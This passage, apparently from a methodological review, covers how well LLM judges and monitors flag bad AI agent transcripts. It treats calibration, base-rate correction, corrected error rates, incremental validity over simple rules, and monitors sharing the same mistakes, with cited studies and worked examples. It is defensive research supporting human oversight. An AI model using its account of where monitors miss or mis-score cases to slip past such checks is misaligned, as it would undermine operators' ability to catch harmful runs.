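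which gives about 2.2 for Kohli's nine judges. However many similar judges joined, the total could not exceed 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, and on a second set of sentences the best member won by 6.5 points. Repeating one judge adds even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes of Qwen3 judges on one benchmark, so five votes would be worth barely more than one.

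Panels do better when their members err in different directions. In the sentence-rating task, Vaugrante and Hagendorff reduced the average deviation from human ratings by 35% to 37% by averaging three models' ratings. If the models' errors had been fully independent and equal in size, the reduction would have been about 42%.

Judges can agree for the same wrong reason, so a unanimous vote may still need checking. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* by Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) estimates the risk of error in each verdict without using correct answers. Its method predicts each judge's verdict from the other judges' verdicts and the judge's own usual leanings. The risk score rises when the panel is close to evenly split, when individual judges are unsure or depart from their predicted verdicts, or when verdicts tend to change after someone swaps the answers or rewords the marking rules. In one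 case, every judge chose the same wrong answer, but the method gave the verdict a risk score of 0.967 out of 1 because the panel was sensitive to such changes.

Across five benchmarks, the panels' majority verdicts were wrong 27% of the time on average. The method was modestly better than simpler measures of uncertainty at identifying these errors. If an operator accepted only the half of verdicts it rated safest, 14.7% of them would still be wrong, compared with 17.4% for the best simpler measure. The method's AUROC for identifying wrong verdicts was 0.702, compared with 0.673.

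### How much of a judge's shortfall is noise?

For a single fixed judge, noise between runs probably explains only a small part of its error. Guo found rank correlations of 0.87 and 0.94 between two runs of the same Opus version. If we treat these as reliabilities, a judge with a true correlation of 0.60 would have an observed correlation of 0.56 to 0.58, so averaging over many runs would add at most 0.04.

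Noise can't explain Advani's customer service result either, where the best judge had an AUROC of 0.64 and the word-count monitor had 0.83. Even if as much as half the variation in the judge's scores among runs with the same true outcome were random, removing that noise would raise the judge's AUROC only to about 0.69, assuming the scores follow normal distributions.

The explanation that formulas outperform experts because experts are inconsistent therefore applies less to a fixed judge than to a clinician. In lens model terms, most of such a judge's errors must come from weighting cues wrongly or lacking knowledge. A formula fitted to the judge's own verdicts would reproduce most of these faults, as would an average of its runs. To correct them, an operator needs checked outcomes, which can be used to fit a formula or, if the judge ranks cases well but flags too many, to reset its threshold.

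Inconsistency is a bigger problem when an operator pools verdicts from different models, prompts and versions, much as Yu and Kuncel pooled ratings from different psychologists. Using a single judge version and prompt removes most of this variation but preserves whatever bias that judge has.

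## Can a monitor's score be read as a probability?

A reviewer can read a score of 0.90 as a 90% chance that the transcript is bad only if the monitor is calibrated, meaning that about 90 in 100 transcripts with that score are bad. AUROC can't test calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a monitor gives every bad transcript 0.02 and every good one 0.01, its AUROC is a perfect 1, but a reviewer who read these scores as probabilities would never open a bad transcript. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) points out that any adjustment that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the AUROC unchanged, even if it makes the probabilities much more or less accurate.

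### Measuring calibration

The usual check groups cases by score and compares each group's score with the share that was truly bad. These results for 100 transcripts are invented:

| Score | Transcripts | Truly bad | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 5 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size. Here it is 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.13. Real scores take many values, so the result depends somewhat on where the analyst draws the boundaries between groups.

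The Brier score is the average squared difference between the monitor's score and the outcome, and computing it doesn't require groups. The outcome is 1 for a bad transcript and 0 for a good one, so a score of 0.9 gives a squared difference of 0.01 if the transcript is bad and 0.81 if it is good. The squared differences in the table add up to 19.4, so the Brier score is 0.194 (lower is better). If the monitor had given the observed shares as its scores, its calibration error would have been zero and its Brier score 0.159. The remaining 0.159 comes from its limited ability to tell good transcripts from bad ones. Its AUROC would be 0.77 with either set of scores.

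Low calibration error alone doesn't make a monitor useful. A monitor that gave every transcript a score of 0.29, the overall share of bad ones, would have no calibration error but wouldn't help anyone choose what to review. Its Brier score would be 0.206, worse than that of the overconfident monitor in the table.

### Logistic regression and the base rate

Logistic regression tends to be calibrated on cases like its training data because fitting it minimises log loss, which for each case is −ln of the probability the model gave to what actually happened. A bad transcript adds 0.1 to the loss if the model gave it a 0.90 probability of being bad, 0.7 at 0.50 and 4.6 at 0.01. Confident mistakes add so much that the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. In an ordinary fit, the average score on the training data equals the share of bad cases, because otherwise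 changing the model's intercept would lower the loss. A model with thousands of word weights can still be overconfident on new cases if it has fitted chance patterns.

The same property causes trouble when the base rate changes. Developers often train on data in which about half the cases are bad, since truly random samples would contain too few bad ones. If only 2% of cases are bad in use, the scores will be far too high. The correction uses odds, the chance that a case is bad divided by the chance that it is good:

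new odds = old odds × (odds of a bad case in use / odds of a bad case in training)

A score of 0.90 means odds of 9. The odds of a bad case were 1 in training and are 0.02/0.98, or 0.0204, in use. The new odds are therefore 9 × 0.0204 = 0.184, a probability of 0.184/1.184, or about 0.16. For a transcript to have a 90% chance of being bad, its original score would have to be about 0.998.

In a logistic regression, this correction only adds ln(0.0204), or about −3.9, to the starting value. If the invented refund formula had come from balanced data, its starting value would fall from −1.5 to −5.4 and the refund's score from 0.85 to 0.10. The order of the cases would stay the same. An operator who doesn't know the new base rate can estimate the change from a labelled sample by choosing the constant that makes the average score match the observed share of bad cases. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side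 Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) uses this method.

The correction assumes that only the base rate has changed. The scores of bad cases must still have the same distribution as in training, and so must those of good cases. The thresholds that Abbasi and colleagues set failed on new tools because this assumption no longer held.

Where the assumption holds, the arithmetic works well. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measured one detector on three datasets. In two of them, 100% and 82% of cases were positive, and 100% and 91% of the detector's alerts were right. In the third, only 10.5% of cases were positive, and 18.3% of alerts were right. A calculation from the base rate and the detector's error rates predicted 17.7% for that dataset, while averaging the results from the other two would have predicted 95.5%.

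The correction can't add information that the scores lack. *MASH-Bench* (2026) applied it to classifiers of mass-shooting risk, using the exact base rate of a new data source. The classifiers still identified none of the highest-risk cases in that source, because the recorded facts didn't distinguish them from the other cases.

### How well do judges know when they are wrong?

A language model judge's confidence can be measured by the number it states, the probability it assigns to the word of its verdict (its token probability), or how often repeated runs agree. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that these measures are not interchangeable. Most studies of judges test whether verdicts held with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time, rather than whether 80% of the cases given a score of 80% are bad.

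*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested six judges that chose the better of two responses. On questions with objectively correct answers, the calibration error of the judges' stated confidence was between 0.07 and 0.21. Running each judge ten times and using the share of runs that agreed as the confidence was no better, with an error of 0.11 to 0.26.

Stated confidence looked much better calibrated on an easier benchmark, with errors of 0.01 to 0.08. Radharapu and colleagues think the judges were just as overconfident there but were usually right. For example, a judge that always claims 95% confidence is calibrated on cases where it is right 95% of the time, and off by 0.30 where it is right 65% of the time. Good calibration on easy cases is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on hard ones. Probes of the judges' activations did better on the harder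 material, with errors of 0.02 to 0.08, but they were trained on thousands of labelled verdicts and were too cautious on the easy benchmark.

Studies disagree about whether a model's stated confidence is better than its token probabilities. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 compare pairs of chatbot answers. The average calibration error was 0.12 for GPT-5's stated probabilities and 0.27 for its token probabilities. But Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, found token probabilities much more useful for detecting unsafe text. When QwQ-32B judged texts without reasoning, at a false positive rate of 1%, its token probabilities caught 31% of unsafe texts and its stated confidence caught 10%.

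The two results can both be right, because Landesberg measured calibration and Chegini and colleagues measured ranking at a strict threshold. Judges tend to give scores in a few round numbers, so different texts can get the same score. If 3% of harmless texts get the top score, no threshold can flag just 1% of them.

Token probabilities also depend on the prompt researchers use to measure them. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept five models' answers to factual questions fixed and changed only the text before each answer. The average token probability was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, changing the text reversed which kind of confidence was better calibrated.

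Reasoning before the verdict usually makes a judge more accurate, but it also makes the probability of the verdict token a poor measure of the judge's uncertainty. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, explain that the verdict repeats a conclusion already reached in the reasoning, so its probability is nearly always close to 1. In one example from Chegini and colleagues, the probability a model assigned to "unsafe" for a harmless message rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. For their fine-tuned safety classifier, reasoning lowered recall from 40.0% to 13.8% at a false positive rate of 1%.

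Reasoning doesn't always have this drawback. When QwQ-32B checked answers about COVID-19 against source documents, reasoning raised recall from 27% to 71% at the same strict setting, probably because it led to few false alarms there. Averaging the scores with and without reasoning gave 79% recall.

Language models can learn to be calibrated in much the same way as a logistic regression. Yaldiz and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 500 labelled content moderation examples, with log loss and without reasoning. Its calibration error fell from 0.17 to 0.04, and its accuracy rose from 82% to 88%. Reinforcement learning with reasoning raised accuracy slightly more, to 89%, but left a calibration error of 0.11. The reward depended only on whether the verdict was correct, so lower confidence in doubtful verdicts earned no extra reward. Logistic regression's advantage therefore seems to come from its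 labels and loss function rather than its simplicity.

### Recalibrating with labelled cases

An operator can also leave the judge as it is and correct its scores afterwards. Platt scaling does this with a logistic regression whose only input is the score's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)):

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

The base-rate correction changes only b, and temperature scaling changes only a. For the invented table of 100 transcripts, a = 0.57 and b = −0.85 would turn scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 into 0.60, 0.30 and 0.11, almost exactly the observed shares. Temperature scaling couldn't do this because it always leaves 0.5 unchanged. Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It replaces scores with observed shares and merges neighbouring groups whose shares are in the wrong order. It needs more labels because it can fit almost any rising curve.

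Afrin and Shihab compared these methods on eight small judges and eight kinds of task, including mathematics, reading comprehension and coding. Each judge stated the probability that an answer was correct. The researchers fitted each correction on either 24 labelled answers from a different task or 16 from the task where they would use it. Without correction, the judges' average Brier score was 0.414.

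| Correction | Labels from | Change in Brier score | Made the score worse in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Another task | −0.147 | 13% of tests |
| Platt scaling | Another task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression | Another task | −0.078 | 33% |
| Platt scaling plus base-rate correction | Another task | +0.023 | 49% |
| Temperature scaling | The same task | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling | The same task | −0.136 | 12% |

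Sixteen labels from the target task helped more than 24 from another task. Temperature scaling did best, which fits Dawes's point that small samples can't support many adjustable numbers. The base-rate correction had to estimate the new base rate from unlabelled scores. It helped in simulations where only the base rate changed, but switching from mathematics to coding changes much more than the base rate.

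The best correction brought the average Brier score down to about 0.24, barely below the 0.25 that a judge would get by always answering 0.5. It mostly made weak judges' scores less extreme. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0.232. Platt scaling lowered this to about 0.18 when fitted on 16 labels from the same task, but raised it to about 0.28 when fitted on labels from another task. This is only one judge, but it suggests that corrections fitted on another task are riskier for good judges, whose Brier scores have more room to worsen.

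Sixteen labels are also too few when bad cases are rare. At a 2% base rate, a random sample of 16 transcripts has a 28% chance of containing at least one bad one. The operator would have to label hundreds of transcripts, or add known bad cases from elsewhere and correct for the base rate.

Recalibrated scores also need a new alert threshold. In another of Afrin and Shihab's tests, a system accepted answers with a score of at least 0.5. Platt scaling lowered so many scores that the share accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the combined penalty for errors and abstentions rose. Recalibration also can't improve a poor ranking. In one of Ivanova and colleagues' tasks, GPT-5.2 output "yes" for nearly every case. Recalibration could help such a judge only if its scores still ranked the cases well.

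### Correcting an overall rate

Operators sometimes need to know how many runs go wrong rather than which ones. A biased judge can be good enough for this if someone has measured its error rates:

true rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a way to correct a measured rate for a test's false positives and false negatives, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language model judges. Suppose a judge with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 650 of 10,000 runs, or 6.5%. The corrected rate is (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02, so about 200 runs are bad. The raw rate is more than three times the corrected one. However, the correction doesn't identify which runs are bad.

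Small mistakes in the error rates matter a lot when bad cases are rare. If the false positive rate were really 6%, the judge would flag about 7.5% of runs, and a formula that still used 5% would estimate that 3.3% were bad instead of the true 2%. Measuring a false positive rate of about 5% to within one percentage point takes roughly 1,800 labelled good runs.

Prediction-powered inference instead takes the judge's rate on all cases and adds the average difference between human and judge verdicts on a labelled sample. Suppose people check 500 random runs and find that 2.0% are bad, while the judge flags 6.6% of the same runs. The difference is −4.6 points. The judge flags 6.5% of all 10,000 runs, so the corrected estimate is 6.5% − 4.6% = 1.9%.

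Lee and colleagues show that the labelled sample must have the same base rate as the full set. If half the labelled runs were bad, the same judge would flag 42.5% of them, 7.5 points below the sample's true rate, and the estimate for the full set would be 14%, far from its true rate. The Rogan–Gladen formula still works when the base rates differ, provided the judge's error rates are the same in the sample and the full set.

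*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends prediction-powered inference even when a judge agrees closely with people. In simulations, statistical tests on raw judge scores often found differences that didn't exist, and for many measures of agreement the problem was worst when agreement was "almost perfect." Arawjo sets a minimum of 15 human labels and advises against using judges whose scores account for less than 20% of the variation in human scores.

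Judges don't always make the estimate more precise than human labels alone. Under Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad cases must be right more than 85% of the time to help even when about half the cases are bad, where the threshold is lowest. When only 2% of cases are bad, it must be right about 98% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on comparisons of chatbot answers was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

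Some operators only need to know whether an agent meets a limit, such as fewer than 5% of its runs being bad. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts that limit into the share of runs a judge would flag if exactly 5% were bad. For the same judge, this is 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 8.75%. The test then subtracts a safety margin for the uncertainty in the judge's verdicts and error rates. With 100 bad and 400 good labelled runs and a 5% risk of wrongly passing an agent, the margin is 1.8 points. The judge must flag less than 6.95% of runs for the agent to pass, so the agent passes with 6.5% flagged. With half as many labels, the threshold would be 6.25% and the same agent would fail. With all 500 labels, about 90% of the variance used to set the margin comes from uncertainty about the judge's false positive rate.

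In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot responses, this test beat human labels alone only when the judge was good enough. Versions of prediction-powered inference usually passed more of the models that should have passed. Feng and colleagues prefer their own test because it shows the judge's error rates, which help the operator choose a better judge.

Those error rates may not carry over from one monitored model to another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large marked two models' answers to biology questions. The gap between its true and false positive rates was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. Because the Rogan–Gladen formula divides by this gap, an error in a small gap has a large effect on the result. In one biology comparison, using the same error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that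 the better model was worse. An operator who replaces an agent should therefore measure the judge's error rates again before comparing the two.

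## What does a judge add to a simple rule, and how should the two be combined?

A language model judge that is less accurate than a simple rule can still be worth running alongside it if the judge gets some cases right that the rule gets wrong. Meehl raised this point about psychological tests in 1959. In 1963 the psychologist Lee Sechrest recommended that anyone who claims a test is valid should show how much it improves on information that is already easy to get. Psychologists call this improvement incremental validity. A personality test can correlate with success at work and still have no incremental validity if the employer could predict success equally well from the application form.

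For two predictors, the calculation needs three correlations. Let r₁ be the rule's correlation with the outcome, r₂ the judge's correlation with the outcome, and r₁₂ the correlation between the rule's scores and the judge's. The best weighted sum of the two explains this share of the variation in outcomes:

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2 × r₁ × r₂ × r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

The rule alone explains r₁², so the judge adds

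gain = (r₂ − r₁ × r₁₂)² / (1 − r₁₂²)

Suppose the rule correlates 0.50 with the outcome and the judge 0.45. The rule alone explains 25% of the variation, and the judge's contribution depends on how closely the two sets of scores agree:

| Correlation between rule and judge | Explained by both | Added by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 25.0% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 25.7% | 0.7 points |
| 0.5 | 30.3% | 5.3 points |
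| 0.3 | 34.9% | 9.9 points |

How much a judge adds depends as much on its overlap with the rule as on its accuracy. A much worse judge, with a correlation of 0.20, would add 4 points of explained variation if its scores were unrelated to the rule's, nearly six times the 0.7 points that the better judge adds at an overlap of 0.8. A gain of 0.7 points is also hard to distinguish from chance, because adding a useless predictor to a formula fitted on 200 cases raises the explained variation by about 0.4 points on average.

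Two accurate monitors must agree somewhat because both track the outcome. With the accuracies in this example, their scores would correlate at 0.50 × 0.45, or about 0.23, even if their errors were unrelated. When their scores correlate at 0.8, their errors correlate at about 0.74, so the monitors mostly make the same mistakes.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* reports that Llama 3 8B's ratings correlated 0.275 with human ratings and Qwen2.5 7B's correlated 0.340, but the two judges correlated 0.531 with each other. According to the formula, Qwen alone explains 11.6% of the variation in human ratings and Llama alone explains 7.6%, but together they explain 12.8%, so adding Llama to Qwen gains only 1.2 percentage points. By the same reasoning, the judge's low accuracy alone wouldn't settle whether it is worth including in an ensemble with Advani's word-count monitor.

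Judges can add a lot when the existing information is poor. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) tried to predict the difficulty of questions in two medical licensing exams. Basic features of the questions had rank correlations of .228 and .100 with actual difficulty. Adding a language model's comparisons of pairs of questions raised these to .425 and .450. Adding the model's direct ratings of difficulty didn't improve the ranking further, presumably because they overlapped with the comparisons.

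### How far can surface form reproduce the labels?

An evaluation that reports only how often a judge agrees with the labels can't show incremental validity, because it doesn't compare the judge with a simpler predictor. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained simpler predictors for several public datasets used to test judges. These predictors used only surface features, such as length, punctuation, formatting, short strings of characters and the number of hedging words. In four of the datasets, each label records which of two responses to a prompt is better, so guessing would match 50% of the labels. The predictors matched 54.7% in RM-Bench, 62.4% in both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 67.4% in MT-Bench. A fifth dataset contains ratings of single responses, so it has no comparable figure.

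RewardBench shows how hard it is to remove such cues. It was designed to keep judges from scoring better by preferring long answers, but the shorter response is the right choice in 59.7% of the released pairs, so a preference for short answers helps instead.

A judge that agrees with 67% of the human votes in MT-Bench may therefore add nothing to a surface rule, or it may have read every answer carefully. We can't tell which from the agreement figure alone. Length may also be a valid cue, because people may really prefer longer answers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't settle this. The cues seem fairly specific to each dataset, since surface predictors did only slightly better than chance in the two cases where the team could train them on one dataset and test them on another.

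Evaluations of agent monitors need the same precaution. In one test from *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a monitor has to find the step where an agent's run went wrong. A predictor that always names the same step finds about a quarter of the 163 failures, half as many as a TF-IDF classifier that reads the current step. Without the fixed guess for comparison, a judge that found a quarter of the failures would look informative.

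Chen and colleagues also tested whether judges respond to changes in what a claim asserts and ignore other changes. The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. The team then edited the claims. Some edits changed only the formatting, tone or clause order. Others made the claim broader, for example by changing "some" to "all", or more forceful, for example by deleting "may". Three people checked whether each edit changed what the claim asserted, which left 96 irrelevant edits and 246 relevant ones.

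On average, the seven judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the irrelevant edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the relevant ones. Stability under irrelevant edits is weak evidence of validity, because a useless judge that gave every claim the same verdict would be perfectly stable.

The 94.5% depends partly on the threshold the researchers chose. Each judge gave a graded score, and they set the threshold so that its verdict stayed the same after at least 90% of the irrelevant edits. With a more sensitive threshold, the judges would have caught more of the relevant edits but also reacted to more of the irrelevant ones. All seven judges were small or cheap models, and their sensitivity varied widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to 56.1% of the relevant edits and Llama 4 Scout to 9.3%. Haiku was also the least repeatable of the seven, giving the same grade again only 41% of the time,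 so an operator who chose a judge by its repeatability would have rejected the most sensitive one.

All seven judges were worse at detecting added force than added breadth (26.2% against 38.3% on average). They did worst on deleted hedges, changing their verdicts only 21.0% of the time. A program that counts words like "may" could help a judge here because it would register most of those deletions, although it couldn't determine whether the evidence justified the hedge.

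### When two monitors make the same mistakes

Combining two monitors helps most when they are wrong about different cases, because a cascade or weighting that chooses between their answers can't be right when both are wrong. Suppose a rule is right on 700 of 1,000 cases and a judge on 730. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on about 81 cases, so the combination can get at most about 919 right. If both are wrong on 220 cases, it can get at most 780 right.

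Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, measured this overlap for two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. A decision model receives a question with a fixed list of answers and returns a probability for each one without writing any text. The researchers compared both with three cheaper models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, which acted as ordinary language model judges. All five models scored the same nine sets of material from seven public benchmarks, including chemistry answers, essays by English learners and chatbot replies. This gave 27 comparisons for each decision model, one per judge on each set.

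| | Jev | Decider |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly more accurate than the judge | 4 | 8 |
| Significantly less accurate | 4 | 5 |
| Within five points of the judge | 8 | 5 |
| Inconclusive | 11 | 9 |
| Share of its most confident errors that the judges repeated | 96.0% | 86.5% |
| Share expected if errors were independent | 50.3% | 47.9% |
| Largest gain from a cascade, cheap judges | 2.7 points | 1.7 points |

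The decision models seldom did significantly worse than the judges, but many of the samples were too small to show that they matched the judges in most comparisons. The difference in cost is much clearer, as scoring everything cost about six cents with Jev and between 29 and 325 times as much with the judges.

To study shared errors, Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident wrong answers from each of the seven sets of material with graded ratings. The three judges gave 252 verdicts on these 84 cases, and 242 (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with an expected 50.3%. The expected share already allows for judges that tend to be too harsh or too lenient in the same way, so that shared tendency doesn't explain the result.

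Some of these errors may be defensible opinions that the models share but that differ from the label. Several people had rated each of 72 of the 84 cases, and they disagreed with one another on 62 of those. The models also used rubrics that the researchers had written, and did not see the instructions given to the original raters. The models therefore probably share less real error than the 96% figure suggests, but the cascades show that they share enough to matter.

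The judges in these cascades received only the decision model's least confident answers. With cheap judges, the largest gain over the best single monitor was 2.7 points when the researchers chose the threshold on the same cases they scored, and 2.5 points when they chose it on other cases. More expensive second-stage models gained at most 1.7 points over the best single monitor of either price. Jev's confidence helped identify its errors on most of the material, but the judges were seldom right where Jev was confidently wrong.

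The Decider was limited for a different reason, which is that it was often the best single monitor already. On the learners' essays, Google's model was right on 52.8% of the ratings that the Decider got right and only 9.4% of those it got wrong. On most of the material, a cascade could still match the best judge for less than half its cost. Cascades that begin with an activation probe have also raised accuracy.

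None of this is evidence about transparent rules, because the Decider is a fine-tuned language model with 27 billion parameters and Jev is a commercial service whose workings its users can't inspect. Two language models might well share mistakes that a formula based on ten behavioural counts would not make. The study does show that a monitor with a different design and a much lower price can still make the same mistakes, so an operator has to measure the overlap.

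It also contains two very simple rules, and both did well against the monitors. On a set of assistant replies from the HelpSteer2 dataset, giving every reply the same rating was right 60.0% of the time. Jev was right 48.6% of the time and the three judges between 39.2% and 54.6%. The Decider reached 63.1%, but its training data included HelpSteer2 labels. On a set of long answers to questions, a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer was right 68.1% of the time, and no monitor differed significantly from it. The judges may still add something to that rule, since they may be right about different answers. To find out, someone would have to fit a formula that uses both.

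People may complement a judge better than another model does. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) compared eight human raters with 17 small open models on 1,600 news summaries. After adjusting for each rater's severity, they estimated how good each summary was and how far its ratings strayed from the statistical model's predictions, which they treat as a sign that a summary is hard to judge. The correlation between human and machine estimates was 0.372 for quality but only 0.145 for difficulty.

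The models had most trouble judging whether a summary was consistent with its source, and people had most trouble judging whether it was coherent. The low correlation for difficulty is partly noise, because eight raters can't measure the difficulty of a single summary precisely. The difference between consistency and coherence is harder to explain as noise, and it suggests that a person could correct some cases that a second model would also find hard.

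### The judge answers questions and a formula combines them

The older research supports having the expert answer separate questions and using a formula to combine the answers, as was done with the pathologists' nine ratings. The comparisons so far have instead tested the judge's overall verdict against a formula.

Daniel Kahneman tried this in the Israeli army in 1955. As he recalls in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), interviewers used to talk to each recruit for 15 to 20 minutes and form a general impression of how well the recruit would do. These impressions had turned out to be nearly useless. Kahneman, who had just read Meehl's book, chose six traits, including responsibility and sociability, and wrote factual questions about each, such as how many jobs the recruit had held and how often they saw friends. Interviewers rated each trait on a five-point scale before moving to the next,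 so that an early good impression would not raise every later rating.

Several months later, commanding officers assessed the soldiers. The sum of the six ratings predicted these assessments much better than the old impressions had, though still far from perfectly. Kahneman had also let the interviewers close their eyes at the end, imagine the recruit as a soldier and give one overall score. To his surprise, this score did as well as the sum, and he gave the two equal weight in the final formula. An expert's overall impression can apparently be useful if it is formed after answering the separate questions.

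*LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared in 2024, describes an early version for language models. People held 223 conversations with technical support chatbots and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 4. GPT-3.5 read each conversation and answered nine questions, one about overall satisfaction and eight about narrower matters such as conciseness and whether the chatbot cited sources. A small neural network, trained on ratings of separate, simulated conversations, then predicted each person's rating from GPT-3.5's answers.

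| Basis for the prediction | Typical error | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| The same rating for every conversation | 0.82 | – |
| GPT-3.5's answer about overall satisfaction | 0.901 | .143 |
| The same answer, adjusted to each person | 0.784 | .211 |
| All nine answers, same weights for everyone | 0.601 | .198 |
| All nine answers, adjusted to each person | 0.422 | .350 |

GPT-3.5's direct answer was worse than a constant guess, but all nine answers combined had about half that guess's error. The error and correlation columns are hard to reconcile, because an error of 0.422 where a constant guess gets 0.82 would normally imply a correlation above .8. The modest reported correlation of .350 is the safer figure. Neither the extra questions nor the adjustment to each person helped much without the other. The combining step is also more complicated than a weighted sum, and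 GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current judges.

When Hashemi and colleagues added people's own answers to the eight narrow questions, the correlation rose to about .72, so the main weakness was GPT-3.5's answers rather than the way the network combined them.

A larger and more recent test, *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), uses an ordinary logistic regression. It had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses. Each judge chose the better response overall and, in separate calls, chose which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail. When two judges preferred different responses, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. Agreement was lower on some of the attributes that matter most, such as factual accuracy (64.2%). But much of the disagreement about which response was better seems to come from how much importance the judges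 give each attribute, which the lens model represents as weights.

Cao and colleagues then replaced each judge's overall choice with a weighted sum of its attribute comparisons. They fitted the weights to the reference labels in each of 17 datasets. Agreement with labels the formula hadn't seen rose from 66.5% to 72.0% on average, and all 21 judges improved. For four judges, the team compared this with other ways of using labels:

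| Judge | Overall choice | Six criteria in the prompt | Same six criteria, fitted weights | 87 criteria, fitted weights | Fine-tuned on all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 66.8% | 68.6% | 69.5% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 68.1% | 70.9% | 71.6% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 74.3% | 75.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.9% | 68.1% | 70.7% | 72.0% | 68.5% |

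Six questions gave most of the benefit of 87, which matters because each question needs two calls, one for each order of the responses. Telling the judge which six criteria to consider also helped, but for three of the four judges, using them in a formula helped more. With only 256 labels per dataset, the formula with all 87 attributes did better than fine-tuning for all four judges. Fine-tuning on all the labels did best for three of them, so operators with many labels may do better to fine-tune the judge.

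The datasets include RewardBench, RM-Bench and MT-Bench, whose labels Chen and colleagues found partly predictable from surface form. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning whether longer or shorter answers tend to win in each dataset. Cao and colleagues found that the preferred responses were wordier in one dataset and less wordy in another. Without RM-Bench, where the labels were especially easy to predict from the attributes, the average improvement falls from 5.5 to 4.0 points. The weights were also specific to each dataset, so an operator shouldn't expect weights from one kind of material to work on another.

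### When the questions leave something out

The formula can use only what the questions cover. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) studied 18 models that pick an agent's next action from a list. Seventeen, including Jev, were fast models that choose without first writing out their reasoning. The team also asked the models factual questions about each situation, such as whether the last action had succeeded and what the agent was carrying. For the six most accurate models, 73% to 85% of wrong choices came in situations where the model had answered every factual question correctly.

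In some test situations, the researchers made sure the facts they asked about were enough to determine the right action. Some models could answer all the factual questions in these situations and could also choose the right action every time from a bare list of the facts. When they had to do both from the full record, their accuracy dropped by 20 to 45 percentage points. Giving them their own factual answers recovered 15 to 28 points, and a short program that worked out the action from those answers was right 96% to 100% of the time. This is close to the pathologists' problem, except that the rule for combining the facts was known in advance rather than fitted to outcomes.

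In realistic situations the same remedy, supplying correct answers to the factual questions, improved nearly all the systems by at most 7 points. The questions had left out the most useful information. In simulated household tasks, giving Jev the next sub-goal added 16 points, while no set of facts added more than 5. Using several systems wouldn't have solved this either, because all 14 of the competent fast ones chose wrongly in the same 141 situations after answering every question correctly, whereas independent errors would have produced no such situations.

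Operators can search for better questions systematically. *AutoMetrics* (2025) has a language model propose criteria for a task, adds existing measures that seem relevant, and uses a regression on human ratings to select and weight both the criteria and the measures. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) recommends giving the judge a fixed interpretation of each criterion and requiring it to support its answers with evidence from the text. A reviewer can then spot a wrong answer more easily.

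Equal weights are a reasonable start when there are no labels for fitting weights. *Prosa* (2026), a test of chatbots on Brazilian Portuguese conversations, has a judge answer yes or no to each item on a list and uses the percentage of yes answers as the score. Dawes's results suggest that this is almost as accurate as using fitted weights, as long as a yes on each item indicates a better response.

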